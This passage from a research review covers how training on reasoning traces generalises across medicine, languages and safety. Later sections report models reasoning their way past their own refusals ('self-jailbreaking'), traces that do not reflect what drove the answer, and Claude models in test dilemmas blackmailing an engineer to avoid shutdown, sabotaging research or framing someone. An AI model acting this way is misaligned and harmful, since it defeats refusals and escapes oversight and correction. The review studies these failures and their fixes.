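For each test question, Jiang and colleagues ranked the correct option by how often the untrained student had chosen it in 64 attempts. Distillation turned 159 majority votes from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had been the untrained student's second most frequent choice. Distillation corrected the answers to only 7 of the 48 questions that the untrained student had never answered correctly.

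This looks much more like elicitation than new medical knowledge. It also explains why the vote improved by 9.4 points when the average share of correct attempts rose by only 4.7, since a small shift is enough to change a close vote.

The researchers think the errors arise because a short answer does little to constrain a long justification. A multiple-choice medical question has four options, and the trace leading to one of them may make twenty claims about symptoms, mechanisms and rejected diagnoses. A false claim about a rejected option usually leaves the answer unchanged. A capable student model can therefore learn to sound like an expert and choose better answers without learning the facts it needs to explain them correctly. It fits this explanation that the reasoning's factual accuracy falls less with a weaker teacher and in larger students, which have probably learned more facts.

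Three other experiments were meant to find where the effect stops.

| Student and test | Accuracy, before → after | Steps judged wrong, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.4 → 92.6 | 6.7 → 11.3 |

In school science, the justification is short and closely tied to the answer, and the student model had little room to improve. Mistral-7B started out so much weaker that training on the traces improved both its answers and its steps, although the judge left 15% of its post-training steps unlabeled.

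The boundary between arithmetic and medicine is less clear than Jiang and colleagues suggest, since errors rose by a factor of 1.7 in arithmetic and 1.6 on MedQA. They treat arithmetic separately because the teacher's steps, 8.8% of which were judged wrong, were already worse than the untrained student's. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether distillation also makes the steps less accurate in subjects where the answer does constrain them.

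One proposed remedy is to teach the facts first. In *MedThink*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student model on explanations of medical knowledge, then on a teacher model's corrections of the student's remaining mistakes. They report improvements of up to 12.7% on general medical tests. These improvements are in accuracy, which also rose in Jiang's experiment even though the reasoning steps got worse.

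### Reading traces to oversee a model

Doctors may read a trace to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, and safety researchers read traces to catch a model planning something harmful. Jiang's results should worry both, because none of the usual signals revealed that the student's steps contained more errors. Its answers became more accurate and its calibration improved. It used words such as "may" and "possibly" about as often as before, even though a hedged step was still about 24 points more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The usual filter for correct answers would leave many of the false steps in the next model's training data.

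The answer may also not depend on the trace at all, a problem familiar from Radhakrishnan's planted errors. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical questions and checked whether 11 open models responded to the changes. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute illness and gave the same answer. Across the clinically meaningful edits, the trace did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

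Two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of a sample of edited questions, so an unchanged answer is not in itself a fault. The traces are stronger evidence of a problem, because only about one in ten mentioned the new detail. A model could in principle take account of a detail without repeating it, but a second count, in which another model judged the meaning of each trace, gave nearly the same result.

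Xu and colleagues also damaged the traces of 14 models, including three commercial ones, and let the models continue. The median change in accuracy was about zero. This doesn't prove that the original steps had no effect on the answer, because the models could still see the question and could have worked out the answer again. In a third test, on nine open models, asking for steps gave no better accuracy than asking for a direct answer. That finding is fragile, because asking for steps lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 12.1 points here, while Thapa and colleagues had seen it raise the same model's accuracy by 7.2 points on an overlapping set of medical tests. Prompts and scoring therefore matter a great deal.

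Jiang's distilled student is a partial exception. Before writing anything, it gave its eventual answer a probability of 0.64, down from 0.75 before training, and it settled on an answer later in the trace. It seems to have relied more on its steps as they became less accurate. Anyone overseeing such a model would need to check the claims in a trace against an outside source and separately test whether changing them changes the answer.

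### English traces and questions in other languages

Language offers a cleaner test of transfer than medicine because researchers can translate a problem without changing anything else. Yong and colleagues tested the s1.1 models, which were trained only on English traces, on 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. The table gives results for models with 14 billion weights.

| Model | English | French | Chinese | Swahili | Telugu | Average of 11 |
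| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 82.0 | 67.6 | 84.0 | 40.4 | 50.8 | 70.9 |
| The same, shown eight solved examples | 88.0 | 68.4 | 83.6 | 46.8 | 53.2 | 74.1 |
| s1.1, trained on English traces | 92.4 | 83.2 | 87.6 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 83.6 | 74.4 | 79.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 67.4 |

s1.1 scored 10.4 points higher than its starting model in English and an average of 10.1 points higher in the other ten languages, so nearly all of the gain carried over. DeepSeek's model did very badly in Swahili and Telugu. Yong and colleagues suspect that its far larger training set, in English and Chinese, caused it to lose ability in those languages.

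The s1.1 models reason mostly in English, whatever the language of the question. For questions in the four languages the researchers examined, at least 92.5% of the sentences in the traces were purely English. Most of the rest quoted a phrase from the question and discussed its meaning in English.

Yong and colleagues made the 14B model write its reasoning in a chosen language, which let them separate understanding a question from reasoning about it. With English questions, the model scored 94.4% when it reasoned in English and 84.0% when it reasoned in Swahili. With Swahili questions, the scores were 59.6% and 44.4%. Reasoning in Swahili therefore lowered the score by 10 to 15 points, while asking the question in Swahili lowered it by 35 to 40. The reasoning had carried over fairly well, but the model's command of Swahili was weak.

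An earlier paper, *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), had much less encouraging results. Making a model think for longer added 20 points on AIME problems in English but an average of only 1.94 points in other languages. The model had 1.5 billion weights, and Yong's group also saw little benefit from longer thinking at that size (1.8 points, against 9.4 for the 14B model). The model's size is a likely explanation for the small gain in other languages, though Son's problems were also much harder.

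Newer work supports strong transfer across languages, with limits. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models by RL in each of eleven languages and tested them in all the others. Much of the gain carried over, and English was often not the best language to train in. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali gave the best transfer to Chinese. Swahili and Telugu benefited less from training in other languages. In *Is continuous CoT better suited for multi-lingual reasoning?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on English traces did significantly worse in other languages than in English. This is consistent with Yong's result, because s1.1 also scores lower in most other languages, and transfer is measured by the gain over the starting model.

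Fine-tuning can also make a model reason in one language even when instructed to use another. The model in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* learned to reason in Greek from supervised fine-tuning alone, but afterwards it never followed an instruction to reason in English. Its base model had failed to follow instructions to reason in Greek 72% of the time.

### Facts and customs across languages

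Facts transfer between languages less easily than procedures. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, Hu and colleagues (a different group from the one that compared RL models) studied the two separately in 2024. They found that reasoning that needed no stored facts transferred almost perfectly between languages, but recall of facts did not.

A related weakness appears when the writing system changes, for instance when a model has learned about a person from texts in one script and is then given the name in another. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) describes using a few hundred training examples to teach two models to begin by considering how the name might look in other scripts. This gave modest improvements, mainly for low-resource languages and for questions that crossed scripts. The training added no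 facts, so the models must have already had some knowledge that they had failed to use.

Cultural common sense combines facts with judgement. Yong and colleagues tested s1.1 on FORK, a set of English questions about food customs around the world, and on COPAL-ID, which asks about causes and effects in Indonesian settings. The fine-tuned model did better overall than its starting model, but giving it more time to think brought no further gain and substantially lowered its score on FORK. On the science questions of the translated exam collection, more thinking added 11.5 points. Yong and colleagues summarise the results as poor generalisation from science to culture, but this does not separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of longer thinking.

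The exam collection also marks which questions depend on a particular culture, but the effect of fine-tuning showed no clear pattern across the two groups. In the humanities, most of the losses were on culture-specific questions, while in medicine most were on the other questions. The evidence suggests that longer reasoning helps little when the model doesn't know the custom, but it doesn't show that maths and science traces damage cultural knowledge in particular.

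Such knowledge is still uneven. Over 350 researchers wrote everyday questions by hand for *Global PIQA* (2025), which found accuracy gaps of up to 68% between languages on translated versions of the same questions. In a cultural parallel to Jiang's result, *CURE* (2025) found that models that judged 75–82% of cultural scenarios correctly often gave fluent but culturally inappropriate explanations.

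### Where writing steps helps at all

Transferring the habit of writing steps to a new subject can raise scores there only if steps help in that subject. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step and direct prompting from 110 papers. Steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy averaged 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

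"To CoT or not to CoT?" also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam collection, as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues had models write a plan for each problem, such as a short Python program, before solving it. Answering immediately after writing the plan gave only part of the benefit. Working through the plan step by step did better, and having a program execute it usually did best. The results suggest that written steps help mainly by carrying out calculations, and that a good breakdown of a problem, like the lists Vicuna learned to write, is of limited use without a capable solver.

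These results concern prompting, mostly in models that had not been trained on long chains of thought. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models that had been, with thinking switched on and off, and found a different pattern on factual questions. The table gives results on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts.

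| Model | Correct, thinking off → on | Hallucinated, thinking off → on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking when "off") | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini (the same) | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 |

All four models answered more questions correctly with thinking on, although these questions involve no calculation. Two of the models also gave more false answers. If both columns are shares of all questions, Gemini declined to answer 58% of the questions without thinking and 30% with it, so it attempted more questions as well as getting more right.

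*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) explains how thinking step by step can help a model recall a fact. It separates facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly from facts it never stored. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts and only 5–15% of the others. This qualifies Sprague's conclusion about knowledge and fits Thapa's results, in which a prompt to think step by step helped more with knowledge-heavy medical questions (8.5 points) than with reasoning-heavy ones (4.7).

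Many tasks still gain little or nothing from thinking. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark that includes 72 such domains, many of which consist of simple factual questions. Some symbolic tasks don't benefit either. On *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B was given one example and scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it. Several of the tasks were already nearly solved without thinking, so a long trace mostly added chances for error.

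The habit of reasoning step by step may also work less well for recalling facts than for the kinds of problems on which it was learned. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added the words "think step-by-step" to questions for four models that already reason by default. The cue made no difference on maths, but it consistently improved the recall of facts, by 1.1 and 1.3 points for GPT-OSS-20B on two sets of questions. The paper's explanation is that RL had trained the models to reason well about maths, but that they do not reason as well as they can when recalling facts. The gains are small, but they suggest that the habit had not transferred completely.

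## Effects on refusals and on acting by written principles

Training on maths traces changes how often a model refuses requests, even though the traces contain nothing about refusal. Ren and colleagues measured this with HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful instructions in ten categories. GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as compliance. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B-Base, along with the share of responses in which the model gave itself reasons to help.

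| Training | Complied | Contained self-justifying passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Maths, tidy solutions only | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Maths, long traces | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The two training sets differ only in the traces. Training on the tidy solutions added ten harmful responses out of 300, which could be due to chance, while training on the long traces added about a hundred. Compliance also rose in Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B, again much more with the long traces.

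Before training on long traces, the models often refused briefly. Afterward, they typically opened with a warning, assumed the request was "for educational purposes", and then gave harmful details surrounded by caveats.

### A habit of getting past obstacles

Ren and colleagues suggest that this is a case of transfer. Training on long traces teaches a model to try another approach whenever one fails. When a request is harmful, the obstacle is the model's tendency to refuse, and the model can use a long trace to find a way around it. If so, the same habit that helps a model answer hard science questions also weakens its refusals.

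Their evidence includes a correlation of 0.979 between the rate of self-justifying passages and the rate of compliance across the saved versions of the model trained on long traces. The researchers call this descriptive and don't treat it as proof of a cause. All the versions come from one training run, so anything else that changed steadily during the run would correlate with compliance too.

The detector is also crude. It flags a response whose reasoning contains more than two phrases from a list that includes legal and ethical warnings and changes of direction. A longer response is more likely to contain three of these by chance, and on ordinary requests the 8B model wrote about 2,800 tokens after training on long traces, compared with 620 after training on tidy solutions. Reasoning that discusses the law before a refusal could also trigger the detector.

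Nearly a third of the responses from the model trained on tidy solutions contained such passages, but the model complied barely more often than the base model. Across its saved versions, the correlation between such passages and compliance was slightly negative (−0.25). Either the passages don't lead to compliance by themselves or the detector picked up something harmless.

The comparison between the two training sets is much better evidence than the correlation, and it shows that the long traces caused most of the extra compliance. It doesn't show that they did so by teaching a habit of getting past obstacles. These base models had no safety training, so their refusals came from pretraining, and training on a large amount of new text may have displaced them. The trained model may also write fuller answers to everything, which would make a rating of 5 more likely. Training on long traces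 that never change approach would help separate these explanations, because Ren's hypothesis predicts that such traces would increase compliance less.

### The same effect in other reasoning models

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, had already found the effect in many open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. On 313 harmful requests, the starting models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. After training on maths, programming or science, the rates were between 60% and 95%. (Yong and Bach counted milder answers as harmful than Ren and colleagues did, so the rates aren't comparable.)

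Some of the affected models were trained only by RL, including one from Huan and colleagues. On-policy training had preserved instruction-following scores in that group's experiments, but it evidently doesn't preserve refusals in the same way.

The models could still recognise harmful requests. Asked directly whether the requests were safe, they answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. In more than 85% of the cases where a model reasoned its way into helping, it had correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its trace. The models had not copied their excuses from the training data either. Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 traces used to train s1.1 and found none of the phrases common in those excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical". These findings fit Ren's idea of a generalised habit better than they fit simple forgetting.

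However, such excuses appeared in only 20% to 60% of the successful harmful requests, so something else must explain the rest. In s1.1-7B, part of the change came before any reasoning. By the last token of the request, the model's activations already leaned towards compliance, while those of its starting model leaned strongly towards refusal.

Yong and Bach also tested whether the excuses have an effect, using 102 examples they had labelled by hand. When s1.1-7B wrote an excuse, they had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving everything before it unchanged. They then compared how the original and rewritten sentences shifted the model's activations along two directions, one associated with compliance and the other with seeing a request as harmful.

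| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten sentence | −0.2 | +0.1 |

This measures activations, not final answers. But the model refused more often when the researchers steered it, just after an excuse, back towards representing the request as harmful. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that excuses contribute to compliance in this model.

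Yong and Bach easily repaired the damage by adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies to s1.1's 1,000 training examples and retraining from the same starting model. The retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests and did as well as s1.1 on maths and science. Since so few examples were enough, they probably restored a tendency that the instruction-tuned starting model already had. About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained an excuse, which is further evidence that an excuse alone isn't enough to make a model comply.

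### Reasoning from a written policy

Those 50 examples follow an approach that OpenAI introduced for its o-series, its first reasoning models. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the approach, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Earlier safety training mostly showed models which answers people preferred and left them to infer the rules.

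To make the traces, OpenAI gave a model a request and the relevant rules, and had it reason about how the rules applied. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompt and fine-tuned on the request, trace and answer, so the model had to learn to recall the rules itself. According to the accompanying paper, *Deliberative Alignment*, nobody had to write traces or answers by hand. BlueDot's *deliberative alignment* explains that a later RL stage used a judge model's score of the answers against the rules as the reward.

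The paper reports that the method also improved behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of request. For example, models trained without encoded or non-English requests still handled both well. The training carried over to new wordings and languages, but the models were still making the decision they were trained to make, which was whether to help with a request under a known policy. However, Yong and Bach cite several groups whose attacks exploited models' reasoning despite this kind of safety training.

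### Training against one bias and testing others

Carry-over is easier to measure in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024). When a user hints at a wrong answer, a model often argues for that answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers tested whether training against this one bias would reduce others.

GPT-3.5-Turbo first answered questions without any hint. It was then fine-tuned to give those same responses when the question included a hint towards a randomly chosen option. Half of the 10,000 examples contained a chain of thought and half contained only an answer. The method needs no answer key. A control model was trained on the same kind of responses, but without hints in the questions.

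The table shows how many percentage points more often a model gave the suggested wrong answer when the misleading feature was present. For "Are you sure?" and the order of responses, it shows how often the model changed its answer. All the test questions came from datasets not used in training.

| Misleading feature | Before | Control | Trained against hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User suggests an answer (the trained bias) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
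| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An example in the prompt has a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| An irrelevant fact mentions one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| The examples judge bets by how they turned out | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| The model must explain a wrong answer already given in its name | 33 | 32 | 25 |
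| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two responses to be compared swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training against hints reduced the bias it targeted by 86% and biases not included in the training by an average of 37%, compared with 12% for the control. The reduction in the black-squares bias is the most surprising, because nobody in that prompt says which answer is right.

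The model seems to have learned to ignore distracting text. This would explain why it did no better than the control when two responses swapped places, since swapping them adds no text to ignore. The training did not make its answers more consistent when the researchers reworded a question, and it lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks where the model must repeat a user's mistakes.

Training on chains of thought contributed only part of the benefit. A model trained on answers alone still showed a 30% reduction in biases it had not been trained on when it reasoned step by step. Varying the wording of the hint mattered more. The main training set included 64 paraphrases of it, and training with a single wording gave a reduction of only 20%.

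### Advice to users and the model's own conduct

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a case where training and use differed more. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes misbehaved when acting as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model about to be shut down could blackmail the engineer responsible. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of texts and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

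| Training texts | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasons for the behaviour | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice texts, a user asked what to do when they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant replied with a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. The assistant had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own.

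None of these texts contained a chain of thought. Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the model's extended thinking, and they use "reasoning" to mean the explanation in the reply itself. The result is therefore about training on stated reasons, not on chains of thought. Still, the model reasoned differently in the tests after this training. In one published example, it listed five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and accepted the shutdown.

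On the three tests alone, training on test-like dilemmas seemed to work nearly as well as training on advice. But even the larger set of dilemmas brought no improvement on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour, in which the model trained on advice did best. Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

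Some of the advice set's advantage may come from better replies rather than from the choice of situation. Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote every reply in that set, but the test-like responses weren't rewritten this way. Without the rewrite, training on the advice set left misbehaviour at 19%, hardly better than no training.

Elicitation is a plausible explanation here too. Claude Sonnet 4 had already received extensive safety training, nearly all of it in conversations without tools. It also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The advice may mainly have led the model to apply its existing values when acting as an agent, while teaching it few new ones.

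### How far alignment training carries

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. These texts contain no example user requests and replies, but training on a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment. In smaller models, the benefit of training on the constitution documents persisted through later RL.

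OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result for a similar method. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, whether the documents had shown aligned or misaligned AIs made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, but the difference in later training may matter most. Anthropic's RL rewarded harmless behaviour, which would have reinforced what the documents taught, while OpenAI's RL trained reasoning.

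Lindsey (2026) gave a more pessimistic account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which came from the same company seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training generalized poorly, and they tested their more successful training on a limited set of scenarios.

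Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each method targeted a problem that researchers could already measure, which is easier than preventing misbehaviour nobody has thought to test for.

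Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. For such a model, the right principle appearing in its trace is weaker evidence that the principle determined what the model did.
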